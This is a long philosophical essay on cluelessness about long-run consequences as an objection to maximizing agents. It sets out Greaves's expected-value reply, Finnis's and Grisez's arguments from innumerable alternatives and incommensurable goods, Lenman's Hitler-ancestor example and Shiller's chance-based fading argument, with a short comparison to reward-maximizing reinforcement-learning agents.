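# Cluelessness about long-run consequences as an objection to maximizing agents

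## What it means to maximize good over the long run

In moral philosophy, an agent is clueless when they cannot tell which of the available acts would have the best consequences overall. Nobody can foresee most of what an act will cause. Some philosophers consider cluelessness a serious objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. The problem arises even in ordinary choices. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves gives the example of someone walking home from work who can either stop to help an old lady across the road or keep walking.

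A consequentialist who counts every effect of helping an old lady across the road must consider more than her safe crossing and the helper's lost minute, which most people would quickly judge a good trade. The helper and the old lady now reach every later point on their routes at slightly different times. They delay some people and let others through sooner, and a few of those people were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds will very probably change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Everything that child does, and whatever follows from it in later centuries, is then a consequence of the decision to help. Greaves thinks that many of these differences, taken singly, are bigger than the good of helping one old lady once.

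So the choice at the kerb is between two complete futures. Let V(help) and V(walk on) be the total value of everything that would follow from helping and from walking on, respectively. A consequentialist wants to know whether V(help) − V(walk on) is positive or negative. Whatever would happen either way cancels out, but the crossing itself is still only one small term in what remains.

The practice of counting so many consequences comes from classic utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven separate views that make up the theory, and a philosopher can consistently hold some and reject others. Three matter most here: an act is right only if its consequences are the best available, consequences for all people or all sentient beings count, and the good minus the bad gives one net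 figure for each act. None of the eleven includes a date after which consequences stop mattering.

The word "maximizing" also applies outside ethics. A maximizing agent is any agent, human or artificial, that chooses the option it ranks highest on a single measure of outcomes, such as human welfare, a company's profit or the score in a video game. It may have no moral views at all. Consequentialism is a view about what makes acts right, and some consequentialists settle for "good enough" instead of "best". The two overlap in an agent that always chooses the option it ranks highest by total good produced, and that agent is the main target of the objection.

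### Values and probabilities

The person at the kerb does not know which future would follow from which act. The usual way to handle this is with credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads thinks heads and tails equally likely. Given credences, an agent can work out an act's expected value, the average of the values the act might produce, each weighted by its probability.

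Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives a small example. An act has a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of an outcome worth −3. Its expected value is

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−3) = 2 − 1.8 = 0.2.

Now suppose that the only alternative is to do nothing, which is certain to be worth exactly 0. An agent that maximizes expected value will act, since 0.2 is more than 0, even though the act has a 60% chance of losing 3 and so will probably turn out worse than doing nothing. The possible gain is large enough to outweigh the more likely loss. So maximizing expected value can recommend the opposite of what an agent would do if it picked whichever option was most likely to turn out best.

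The same arithmetic makes remote effects hard to ignore. If an act raises the probability of an outcome worth 10,000 by one in a thousand, that adds 10 to the act's expected value, fifty times what Hooker's act is worth in total. A very unlikely outcome can still dominate the sum if it is big enough and the choice affects its probability.

Hooker describes several options for which probabilities should go into the sum. They might be the agent's own beliefs about what is likely, the beliefs common among the people around the agent, or whatever the evidence available at the time supports, even if nobody has drawn the right conclusion from it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob gives his children a hamburger without noticing that the meat is rotten, though he would have noticed if he had been paying attention. Serving the hamburger had a good expected value according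 to Bob's own beliefs, but not according to the evidence in front of him. Greaves uses the agent's credences and mentions evidence-based probabilities as an alternative, adding that little in most of her argument depends on the choice. The choice probably matters more where evidence is thin, because an agent can always come up with some number, whether or not anything supports it.

### Turning out best and looking best

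One act can be better than another in two senses. It is objectively better if it would in fact have better consequences, whatever anyone believed beforehand. It is subjectively better if it has higher expected value, given the agent's credences when deciding.

An act can be right by one standard and wrong by the other. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, Alice meets a runaway teenager who wants to get home. She buys the teenager a bus ticket, reasonably believing that this will help, but the bus crashes in a freak accident and the runaway dies. Alice did the wrong thing by the objective standard and the right thing by the subjective one. Some utilitarians accept that she acted wrongly but say that nobody should blame her for it. Others think any theory on which she acted wrongly is mistaken, and they take this as a reason to judge acts by their expected or foreseeable consequences.

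Hooker regards the dispute as unsettled, and each side has a point. Harms that happen matter more than harms that only might have happened, which favours looking at actual results. But telling an agent to do whatever will in fact turn out best doesn't help them decide.

The objective standard also needs careful wording. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, changes the example so that the alternative to helping the old lady is going to the pub. Suppose the agent helps her. Then the trip to the pub never takes place, and a trip that never takes place has no consequences, good or bad. To compare the two acts at all, a consequentialist has to talk about what *would* have followed if the agent had gone to the pub, perhaps up to the end of history. (Hájek doubts that there is a fact of the matter about that.)

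Much of the debate about cluelessness depends on distinguishing the option that will actually turn out best from the option with the highest expected value. An agent can know which option has the higher expected value while knowing almost nothing about how things will turn out. For example, someone offered a bet on a fair coin at generous odds can't predict the toss, but knows that taking the bet has a higher expected value than declining it.

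### A standard for acts and a way of choosing them

A natural first reaction is that nobody could live that way. No one can work out the consequences of every act for every person for all time, and anyone who tried would never finish deliberating, even about whether to cross a road.

Consequentialists' standard answer is to separate a criterion of rightness, which is a complete account of what makes acts right, from a decision procedure, which is a method an agent uses to make up its mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with golf. The laws of physics govern the flight of the ball, but golfers don't need to calculate forces when they plan a shot. Similarly, a stock's total return determines whether it is a good investment, yet an investor may do best by buying an index fund without trying to pick the stocks with the highest returns. The answer goes back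 to the classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, who all denied that people should consult the general good before each act.

Hooker goes further and argues that calculating expected values would be a bad everyday procedure, even by consequentialist standards. People often do not know all their options, the possible results, or how likely each result is, and finding out can take more effort than it saves. Someone who spends months researching which of two cheap bicycles to buy, and meanwhile loses 45 minutes every working day by walking, has wasted more than the better bicycle could be worth. People also miscalculate, usually in their own favour. Because everyone knows this, nobody could put much trust in neighbours who would lie or steal whenever they calculated that doing so was best. Nearly all consequentialists therefore recommend familiar rules for daily life: do not attack people,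 steal, lie or break promises; take special care of your own children; help others where you can; prevent disasters.

The decision procedure that consequentialists recommend, which is to follow rules such as the one against lying, can lead you to an act that is wrong by their own criterion. Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, and you follow the rule and say so. The boss is annoyed, relations between you sour, and a lie that nobody would have discovered would have had better consequences. If you could foresee the annoyance and knew that nobody would catch the lie, telling the truth was wrong on the expected-value version of the criterion too. Consequentialists can accept this, because the best available procedure can still sometimes lead to a wrong act.

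The distinction answers the worry about impossible calculations but does less to answer the worry about the long run. Consequentialists recommend rules because following them has better consequences, and the consequences of following a rule stretch as far into the future as those of a single act. A person who wonders what one good deed will lead to over a thousand years can wonder the same about a lifelong habit of good deeds. The two sides dispute, among other things, whether habits are any easier to assess than single acts.

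### Horizons, discounts and rewards

Two further terms describe how far ahead an agent looks. The horizon is the length of future time over which an agent counts outcomes. It can differ from the length of the task, since an agent could send a message in one second and count everything the message leads to for a century. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which an outcome's weight is multiplied for each step it lies in the future. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0 only the immediate outcome counts, and with γ = 1 every outcome within the horizon counts in full. Classic utilitarians in effect put no limit on the horizon and set γ to 1.

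These terms come from the engineering of artificial agents, where maximizing is an explicit design choice. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, its environment responds, and a number called the reward scores the result. Developers typically train such an agent to maximize a sum of rewards over time. In the version that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents as the field's objective, the sum is discounted, so that the quantity to maximize is the expected value of

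r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Murphy points out that choosing a policy (a rule for picking actions) so as to maximize the sum of expected rewards is an instance of maximizing expected utility. Formally, then, the setup closely resembles that of the consequentialist at the kerb, with reward in the place of goodness.

The resemblance has limits. Rewards measure whatever the developers decided to score, which is seldom the good of everyone for all time. The expectation is calculated with the actual probabilities of the environment's responses, which developers usually do not know, so the agent has to learn from experience. The gap between criterion and procedure also reappears. Training selects a policy by its sum of rewards, but the trained policy can go straight from a situation to an action without adding anything up. The training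 criterion therefore doesn't settle whether the trained system itself ranks its options by that sum.

To rank options, a human or artificial maximizer needs a total of the good each would produce and some way of estimating it, and critics have objected to different parts of this requirement. The legal philosopher John Finnis holds that the total makes no sense, because the basic human goods share no common scale for adding them up. James Lenman objects that the total is unknown. In the summary given by Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, people are so ignorant of what their acts will lead to that consequentialism can provide no basis for ethical guidance. Greaves thinks that expected value can handle much of this ignorance, but that in some important cases the evidence about long-run effects points in opposite directions and does not rank the options.

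## Finnis: the reckoning of consequences has no natural end

Finnis's objection to maximizing applies however much an agent can foresee. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, Finnis (1980) argues that reasonable choices have to meet nine requirements, among them a coherent plan of life and no arbitrary preference for some persons over others. The sixth requirement, efficiency, is that people should do good by methods that work, and to that extent should judge their acts by the consequences. Finnis thinks it is a mistake to treat this one requirement as the whole of morality.

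Finnis rejects the instruction to choose whatever will yield "the greatest net good on the whole and in the long run". He rejects it as a way of choosing both single acts and rules, so a consequentialist can't avoid his objection by evaluating rules or habits instead of acts. His version of the instruction only requires the agent to pick the best act "so far as one can see", so his objection is not that nobody knows the actual future.

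### Innumerable alternatives

The passage that comes closest to the problem of cluelessness is only a few sentences long, in section V.6 of the book. In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. Consequentialism tells an agent to make the choice that can be expected to produce more net good than any alternative.
2. To find that choice, the agent has to compare all the alternatives. (Finnis leaves this step unstated.)
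3. The alternatives open to an agent are innumerable.
4. So a genuine assessment of them "could never end, and could begin anywhere".
5. Nobody has reason to begin an assessment that cannot finish and has no proper starting point. (This step is also unstated.)
6. So nobody has reason to begin this one.
7. Yet people do announce results. Something other than the calculation must have cut the list short, and Finnis thinks it is usually a goal they already wanted.

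In V.6, Finnis says the reckoning has no natural end because the list of alternatives has none. He does not appeal to the length of the future. Someone at the kerb can help the old lady across or walk on, but can also stop the traffic, ring the council about a crossing, or catch a bus to the hospital and volunteer there. They would have just as many options this afternoon even if the world were going to end in a week.

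A long list of options doesn't by itself make the best one impossible to find. Suppose a farmer can spread any amount of fertilizer, x, between 0 and 10 bags, and the yield is x(10 − x). The farmer has infinitely many options, but a short calculation shows that 5 bags is best. This works because the options lie along one line and a single formula covers them all. The options at the kerb have no such order, and the argument probably gets most of its force from the second half of step 4, the claim that the assessment could begin anywhere.

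Step 7 explains how people get answers anyway. One of Finnis's examples is a government determined to raise national wealth through collective farms. It focuses on "the" good consequences of succeeding and "the" bad consequences of failing, and then calculates that it should take the quickest route to the goal, which may be to liquidate the farmers. A critic can use the same method to condemn the policy by considering other alternatives, later effects, or the lives the farmers would have led. Finnis considers both calculations senseless. The long run does enter the argument here, as one more thing that people can consider or ignore depending on the answer they want.

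This is often right as a psychological claim, but Finnis takes his examples from what he regards as grave wrongs: torture, the bombing of civilians, and the cover-up of a crime to win re-election. A family that compares three flats and takes the best has also cut the list short, but nobody suspects it of rationalizing.

### Unworkable and senseless

A consequentialist might answer that moral problems are hard and people should simply do their best. Finnis finds this answer in the philosopher G. J. Warnock, who was not much impressed by the difficulty of comparing one person's happiness with another's, since people somehow make such comparisons. Finnis thinks Warnock has missed the point. He says the consequentialist method is notoriously unworkable, but his main objection is that the instruction to maximize good is senseless.

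Counting the grains of sand on a beach is unworkable but not senseless, because there is a number even though no one has time to find it. Finnis's example of a senseless task is awarding a prize for "writing the most essays in the shortest time". If one competitor hands in three essays tomorrow and another hands in twelve next week, more careful judging won't find the winner, because the rules include no way to weigh essays against days. Finnis thinks "the greatest good of the greatest number" has the same fault, because it leaves open whether to maximize the total, the average or the position of the worst off, or to make everyone's share equal. Consequentialists can repair this particular fault by choosing one of these, and many choose the total, but Finnis replies that they have no consequentialist reason for the choice.

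His deeper reason for the charge is that goods are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale on which to measure them against each other. Finnis thinks people could add up goods only if human beings had one overriding goal, or if everything they pursue shared a common factor such as the satisfaction of desire, and he denies both. He holds that life, knowledge and friendship are each basic, and that adding them together makes no more sense than adding the size of a page, the number six and the mass of a book. In a Postscript to the second edition (2011) he extends this to choices within a single good. A beach holiday and a mountain holiday, for example, each have an appeal the other lacks. Koons, a critic who also draws on Thomas Aquinas, rejects a thesis this strong and offers two accounts of how people can weigh goods of different kinds. If Finnis is right, an agent could not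 rank the options by their value alone, however much the agent knew.

The argument about innumerable alternatives is separate from this one. Finnis lists it among several further ways in which consequentialism is "arbitrary", and he says that overcoming human limitations would not cure them. That seems too strong for this argument, which by itself shows at most that no one can complete a certain kind of deliberation. Consequentialists can accept this if they treat the greatest good as a criterion of rightness and recommend some other procedure for daily life, because an act may be the best of innumerable alternatives even if nobody could ever have picked it out. Finnis needs the charge of senselessness to challenge the criterion itself.

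### The unknown future

Finnis says fairly little about the future as such. In the 2011 Postscript, he remarks that people choose without being able to foresee the late circumstances of their own lives, and as members of a human community that extends into an "unknown future". He also says that V.6 "can stand", and refers readers to his later essay *Commensuration and Public Reason* (1997). By his own summary, he adds in that essay that a choice can create a new world, that choices shape the character of whoever makes or approves them, and that there is no objective theory of probabilities or of how to weigh them against good and bad outcomes.

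The remark about probabilities matters most for the long run. If the evidence supports no particular probability for, say, a war three centuries from now, then an expected value based on the evidence has a gap in it. The Postscript states this in a clause and gives no argument for it. Nor does Finnis combine it with the point about alternatives to show that a reckoning of consequences must run on without limit through time. (In V.7 he does call the side effects of our choices incalculable, and he thinks it often reasonable to leave all of them out of account.)

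Germain Grisez, the Catholic philosopher whom Finnis credits with most of the analysis behind the nine requirements, addresses the long run more directly in *Christian Moral Principles* (1983). There he criticizes proportionalism, the view of some Catholic theologians that in a conflict it is right to choose the lesser evil. He starts from the doctrine of providence, which holds that God permits bad things only to draw good from them. Anything a person manages to do must then fit into God's plan, and so be for the best on the whole. A believer who also thought that the best overall result makes an act right would have to accept the rule "If in doubt about what is right, try anything". Grisez takes this to show that proportionalism confuses human responsibility with God's. He concludes that people are not responsible for the greater good "generally and in the long run", because only God knows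 what it is.

Readers who don't believe in providence have no reason to accept the first half of this. They may still accept that no human knows what is best in the long run, but that is a claim about ignorance. It fits awkwardly with the charge of senselessness, because if God knows what the greater good is, there is something to know. Grisez could perhaps reply that God's knowledge doesn't take the form of a sum.

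### Calculations that do end

Finnis still accepts some kinds of calculation. Right after saying that the assessment of alternatives should never begin, he adds that nobody should ignore foreseeable consequences, and he lists comparisons he considers reasonable. Where some damage is inevitable, it is better to stun someone than to wound them, and better to wound than to kill. A remedy that both relieves pain and heals is better than one that only relieves pain. People can use market prices to compare costs and profits, and cost-benefit analysis to compare techniques for reaching a definite objective.

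A definite objective makes the last of these possible. Finnis (1990), in *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning*, describes technical reasoning as the search for efficient means to a particular state of affairs. Engineers who want the cheapest of four bridge designs that will carry a 40-tonne lorry know what to count and when they have finished. Basic goods such as life, knowledge and friendship are open-ended. Indefinitely many people can share in the good of life, on indefinitely many occasions, so no achievable goal would exhaust it. In Finnis's example from law, a judgment that settles a dispute achieves something definite, but for the sake of just harmony between people, which no number of judgments completes. A person told to maximize a good like that has no finished state to work towards, and so needs some other reason to stop.

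Finnis thinks that communities often set a standard by making a decision. Driving faster than 10 miles an hour kills people, and most communities have decided to accept the risk. He sees no rational grounds for criticizing a community that chose a limit of 10 miles an hour and accepted the economic cost. But once a community has settled on faster traffic, its decision gives courts a standard. A driver who goes at 60 can't reasonably call another driver negligent merely for going faster than 10.

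This looks like what the government in the farming example did, since in both cases a prior goal ends the calculation. Finnis distinguishes the cases by how people arrive at the goal and what they say about the result. A reasonable commitment has to satisfy the other requirements, including fairness between persons, which the officials disregarded. They also presented their answer as the greatest good overall, whereas the traffic planner claims only to have served a purpose that the community adopted.

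The two remedies can be compared without a goal of this kind, because one offers everything the other does and something more. Boyle, Grisez and Finnis (1990), in *Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)*, accept such reasoning as a first step in any deliberation, to eliminate inferior options, but deny that it goes much further. Two critics had imagined Jane, a utilitarian who judges that giving her money to the poor would do more good than buying a second house, but buys the house anyway. Boyle and colleagues reply that if the gift really included every benefit of the house, she would have no reason left to buy it, only an urge. In fact the house offers family holidays that the gift does not, so the gift is not a greater good in this strict sense. Most consequentialists use "greater" in a weaker sense, to mean that the benefits add up to more.

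### The nuclear deterrent

Finnis and his colleagues made nuclear deterrence their main test of aggregation, the practice of adding up goods and bads to reach a decision. During the Cold War, the United States threatened to answer a Soviet nuclear attack with unacceptable damage. *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent* (Grisez 1982) gives the destruction of 20 million Soviet citizens as an example of such damage. The United States risked nuclear war if it kept the threat and Soviet domination if it gave the threat up.

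Consequentialists argued for both answers. As Boyle and colleagues describe it, each side judged that its reasons outweighed the other side's and concluded that its own policy promised less harm. Grisez says there is no scale for this weighing, and that people choose first and then call their choice the lesser evil. He quotes an admission by Richard McCormick, in his view the theologian who had tried hardest to defend the method: "Somehow or other, in fear and trembling, we commensurate."

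The case also shows how quickly the list of alternatives grows. The obvious ones are keeping the deterrent and disarming unilaterally. Grisez also mentions keeping the threat while negotiating mutual disarmament, keeping it in public while the leaders secretly resolve never to carry it out, and building forces that could win a nuclear war justly. He raises these for other reasons, mostly to reject them, but a calculation that compared only the first two policies would omit them.

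Forecasts of each policy's consequences have no obvious last stage either. Grisez did not doubt that if the West disarmed, the Soviet Union would reduce it to puppet status and, if necessary, fight terrible wars to dominate rivals such as China. But he thought Soviet leaders would then have no enemy left to blame for their failures, and the inadequacy of Marxism would become plain. Disarmament looks worse to someone who stops at the first stage of this forecast than to someone who goes on to the second. The Soviet Union in fact dissolved in 1991, while both sides were still armed.

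Grisez's own verdict did not depend on any forecast. He argues that a terrorist who will set off a bomb only if his demands are refused is already a murderer at heart, even if he hopes that no one will die. Likewise, a sincere threat to destroy cities includes a conditional will to kill innocent people, which he holds is always wrong. *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (Finnis, Boyle and Grisez 1987) reached the same conclusion that the policy was unjustifiable. The three did not think the alternative was comfortable, and the review of their book in The New York Review of Books opens by quoting their view that common morality also required the West to oppose the Soviets.

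The dispute over deterrence proves little about aggregation. Consequentialists came down on both sides, but that is weak evidence that the question had no answer. Finnis himself, writing about legal disputes, calls disagreement a mere fact about people, with no logical bearing on who is right. The dispute fits his view, but it would fit equally well if one policy was better and no one could work out which.

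### Short lists and differences

A defender of maximizing can reply that Finnis overstates the task. An agent has to rank only the options on its list, not everything it could do. With four options, three comparisons are enough to find the best. *Option Ranges*, an essay on which options agents should consider, similarly distinguishes the options an agent has from the ones she considers. It says the two sets should differ, since the first is too large for anyone to deliberate about.

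Finnis does not discuss this reply in V.6, so this is a reconstruction of his likely answer. He would probably ask where the list came from. The best option on a list need not be the one with the greatest net good on the whole, which the instruction required. If the agent chose the list by maximizing, it first had to compare possible lists, and there are far more lists than options. Twenty options, for example, make over a million lists. If the agent got the list from a habit, a goal, a tradition or some other source, then that source partly determined its choice.

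The consequentialist can fairly respond that agents should stop searching once another option is unlikely to be worth the trouble of finding it. That works well for someone choosing a cheap bicycle, because people have bought bicycles before and know roughly how much better the next one might be. No one had comparable experience of nuclear disarmament. So the response works best where the agent already has a definite purpose, and Finnis never objected to calculation in such cases.

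Still, the reply seriously weakens step 5, because a search can be worth starting even if it is never finished. If one of two policies is better than the other, it is useful to know which, even if a third policy that nobody has thought of would be better than both. Finnis can resist this only by denying that "better" means anything in such a case, and then his argument no longer depends on the number of alternatives.

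Another reply is that an agent can compare two acts without estimating the expected value of each. In *Actual Utility, The Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (2006), Fred Feldman doubted that expected value could rescue utilitarians from the complaint that their theory is impractical. According to Greaves, he assumed that an agent must estimate the expected value of each act to find which is higher. She answers in a footnote that this is unnecessary and far harder than the task the agent faces. Similarly, two people standing on the same floor can tell who is taller without knowing the floor's height above sea level.

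The arithmetic bears her out. Suppose that the value of a future is the sum of the values of the events in it. Then for two acts A and B,

EV(A) − EV(B) = Σ (a − b) × v,

where v is the value of a possible event, a is its probability if the agent does A, and b is its probability if the agent does B. An earthquake that is equally likely either way contributes (a − b) × v = 0, however many people it would kill. The agent can ignore it, along with everything else that the choice makes neither more nor less likely.

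Greaves's point is a good answer to Feldman, but it does little to answer the argument in V.6, because it shortens each comparison without reducing the number of comparisons. If the point were used against the charge of senselessness, Finnis would probably reply (this is again a reconstruction) that subtracting needs a common unit just as much as adding does. The difference between Jane's gift and her house would then be as undefined as the two totals.

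Grisez makes a similar point about rough estimates. An estimate, he says, is a guess based on experience with measurements, so nobody can estimate a proportion of good to bad without being able to describe how to measure it. This standard is demanding, since people could tell which of two stones was heavier long before they had units of weight. But they could also have described a test, such as hanging the stones from the two ends of a beam, and Grisez thinks consequentialists have no comparable test. If he is wrong, the difference in value between two acts is a real quantity, but an agent still has to find out whether it is positive or negative when most of what determines it lies in the future.

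## Lenman: most effects are unknown, and the expected-value reply

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argues that nobody can find out which act would have better consequences. He mostly grants that one act would have better consequences than another, though in a sentence that Hájek quotes, he suggests that there may be "nothing here for even God to know". He does not develop that thought. He objects that people can foresee only a tiny part of an act's effects and can infer almost nothing about the rest from that part.

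Lenman's best-known example is set around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany. A bandit called Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman named Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Suppose Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If Richard had killed her too, Hitler would never have existed, so by consequentialist standards Richard may have been wrong to spare her.

Angie is less unusual in being an ancestor of Hitler than she may seem. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, points out that Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places in Angie's generation, or roughly 10³⁰. That is vastly more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must fill many places each. Shiller infers that most people of Angie's time who have any twentieth-century descendants were ancestors of Hitler. They were also ancestors of a great many other people,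 and a full account of the effects of Richard's mercy would have to include what all of those people did.

Sparing Angie was an identity-affecting act: it changed which people would later be born. Introducing two future parents to each other also does this, and many other acts, such as helping an old lady across the road, do so less directly. Shiller estimates that the number of changed identities at least doubles with each generation. At that rate, one changed birth leads to more than a billion after thirty generations.

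MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) reconstruct the argument in nine steps. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. Identity-affecting acts, and acts that lead to them, usually have massive effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most morally significant acts are like this, and so are many that seem trivial. Their foreseeable effects are a drop in the ocean of their actual effects.
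3. Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
4. So if consequentialism is true, it is nearly impossible to know whether most morally significant acts are right.
5. Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust was dramatically identity-affecting, so it would be nearly impossible to know whether he acted wrongly.
6. But people do know that he acted wrongly.
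7. So consequentialism is false.

Another worry in the notes is that, if Lenman is right, consequentialism is no use as a decision procedure, or even for choosing one. That would undercut the usual advice to follow familiar rules in daily life.

One way to resist step 2 is to count fewer things as consequences. In ordinary speech, someone else's voluntary act often breaks a causal chain, so Hitler caused the Holocaust and Richard did not. But this may stray too far from the spirit of consequentialism. For example, the reasons for giving to famine relief don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused the famine.

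### Ripples and cancellation

An older answer is that effects fade. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore suggested that later events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whatever the agent did, so eventually an act makes only slight differences, spread over a wide area. J. J. C. Smart wrote more confidently in 1973 that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond". Moore thought practical ethics needed some such assumption, but, as Burch-Brown notes in *Clues for Consequentialists*, he said no one had ever shown it to be true.

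The facts about conception count heavily against it. Greaves argues that the number of people whose identity depends on an act grows from one generation to the next. Different people might still produce much the same history, and Tolstoy suggested that even Napoleon made no difference to events. Cowen (2006), in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, replies that a few influential individuals are enough to change the course of history. Even if most births had no effect on politics, Europe would have been very different without Hitler.

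Perhaps the effects last but cancel out, with the good ones offsetting the bad. Greaves answers this with the theory of random walks. Suppose that an act has n hidden effects, each worth either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that each is independent of the others. The average total is 0. But the total in any one case is usually some way from 0, and the typical distance grows with the square root of n. (Each step has a variance of 1, independent variances add up to n, and the average distance from zero is about 0.8 × √n.)

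The last column shows how often the act is better overall when we add a foreseeable benefit of 1, the same size as a single hidden effect, to its hidden effects.

| Hidden effects | Typical distance from 0 | Distance as a share of n | Chance that the act is better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% | 50.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 0.08% | 50.04% |

A consequentialist cares about the absolute size of the imbalance, and 80 is far more than the benefit of 1 that the agent could foresee. People who expect effects to cancel are probably thinking of the third column, where the imbalance shrinks towards zero as a share of everything that happens.

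The model is crude, since real effects differ in size and depend on one another, but a more realistic model probably wouldn't make the effects much more likely to balance out. A few very large effects make a close balance less likely, and dependence would produce one only if later effects tended to undo earlier ones. A driver who gains ten seconds on the road can lose them at a traffic light, but no one has found anything similar for births. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that either of two acts would in fact turn out better. So Lenman seems to be right on the objective standard.

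### Whether chance makes effects fade

Shiller tries to rescue Moore's idea by appealing to a possibility that Lenman set aside, that the world contains genuine chance. If it does, an act leaves open a huge number of futures, each with some probability. Lenman thought this would make matters "even more intractable for consequentialists". Shiller thinks it makes them easier, because two acts can leave open different futures and still make a war or a dictator about equally likely. Similarly, putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't change the odds of drawing it after a fair shuffle. Richard's mercy made it possible for Hitler himself to exist, but after two thousand years of chance events, it may not have made someone *like* Hitler any more likely.

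Shiller illustrates this with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. Someone tosses the first coin, keeps using it while it lands the way it is biased, and switches coins whenever it doesn't. The same rule then applies to the other coin. Each toss multiplies the influence of the starting coin by 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, so the chance that toss n matches the starting coin's bias is

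½ + ½ × 0.96ⁿ.

That gives 98% for the first toss, 50.8% for the hundredth and 50.01% for the two-hundredth, so the choice of starting coin matters a great deal at first but hardly at all later.

The general argument starts from the statistical fact that large random samples from one population closely resemble each other. Shiller argues that the futures an ordinary act leaves open are like a random sample of all the futures that were open before, because the act's later effects depend on countless coincidences and pass through other events that are as influential as the act itself. The samples are also enormous. Shiller roughly estimates that there are 10³¹ possible totals of human welfare, while a deck of cards has about 10⁶⁷ possible orders. If each order led to a different future, one shuffle would supply about 10³⁶ futures for every possible total.

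Shiller's argument fails if the world is deterministic, and Shiller accepts that this is unsettled. Shiller also allows that some special acts set a lasting trend. A bigger problem is that the argument needs a very precise result. Shiller calls an act's effects massive only if they noticeably shift the probabilities of things people care about, but a consequentialist multiplies probabilities by values. Suppose the future holds 10¹⁸ lives. An act that raises the probability of saving them all, rather than losing them all, by one in 10¹⁵ is worth a thousand lives. With 10⁶⁷ futures, chance alone would produce a far smaller difference than that. But any bias common to the samples would also have to be negligible at this scale, and analogies with cards and dice can't establish that.

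### Mirror-image possibilities

Most consequentialists don't need to assume that effects fade, because they can reject step 3 and judge acts by expected value. Greaves gives this reply in detail.

Helping the old lady across the road might somehow lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. For every story of this kind there is a matching one in which walking on leads to the dictator, and nothing in the evidence makes either more plausible. So the agent should have the same credence in both. Call that credence p, and let D be the harm the dictator would do. Together the two stories contribute

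p × (−D) + p × D = 0

to the difference in expected value between helping and walking on. The result is 0 however large D is. The same goes for stories about saints, plagues and inventions, as long as each has its mirror image.

Only the foreseeable effects remain in the sum. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if the agent has overall reason to think it more likely on one option than on the other, even if it is remote or improbable. If helping the old lady cuts her risk of being run over from one in a hundred thousand to one in a million, that is a foreseeable effect, although she would almost certainly have been fine anyway. Greaves calls the agent's predicament in such cases "simple cluelessness", meaning ignorance of long-run effects where every story favouring one act has an equally plausible mirror image favouring the other.

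In the expected-value reply, possible effects offset each other in the agent's reckoning before anything has happened. This differs from the claim that the actual effects cancel out, which they usually don't in the random walk. Someone whose act has 10,000 hidden effects has only a 50.4% chance of having picked the better future, yet the expected gain is exactly 1, the same as if the act had no hidden effects.

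The reply also deals with the case of Hitler. The Holocaust foreseeably killed millions of people, and the bare possibility of distant benefits was matched by an equal possibility of distant harms. Hitler therefore acted terribly by the standard of expected value, and we can know this without knowing the long-run effects of what he did.

### The principle of indifference

Lenman replies that the equal credences need a justification. He says they rest on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal credence when the evidence favors none of them over the others, and he thinks this principle is false.

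Greaves agrees that the reply needs something like this rule about evenly balanced evidence. An agent might admit to having no evidence either way, yet have a credence of 0.9 in a million that helping will lead to the dictator and 0.1 in a million that walking on will. If the dictator would kill 20 million people, helping leads to 16 more expected deaths than walking on, so the agent leaves the old lady at the kerb. Without some such rule, no one could say what this agent has done wrong.

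The principle can contradict itself. If you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and that each book's cover has a single colour, you have no evidence about whether the book will be red or not red, so your credence in red should be ½. But the book could also be any of ten colours, including red, and you have no evidence about which, so your credence in red should be 1/10. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions, where a partition is a way of dividing up the possibilities.

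In the book case neither division is especially natural, so a defender could say that the principle doesn't apply. That is harder to say about continuous quantities. Suppose you know only that a car took between one and two minutes to drive a mile, so its average speed was between 30 and 60 miles an hour. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible times, you are 50% confident that the speed was above 40, but if you spread it evenly over the possible speeds, you are 67% confident. Time and speed seem equally natural. Problems like this have persuaded many philosophers to give up the principle and look for constraints on credence in observed frequencies and known mechanisms.

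Greaves thinks they have given up too much. The paradoxes refute the principle in its unrestricted form, but some restricted version may still be true, and people rely on one all the time. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should have a credence of ½ in heads. Doctors can use the results of a drug trial to decide how confident to be in the drug only if they begin with some credence, and the standard procedure is to begin with a "flat" one that favours no hypothesis. Greaves admits that nobody knows how to state the right restriction, and she relies on intuition to say that the restricted principle covers the stories about the old lady.

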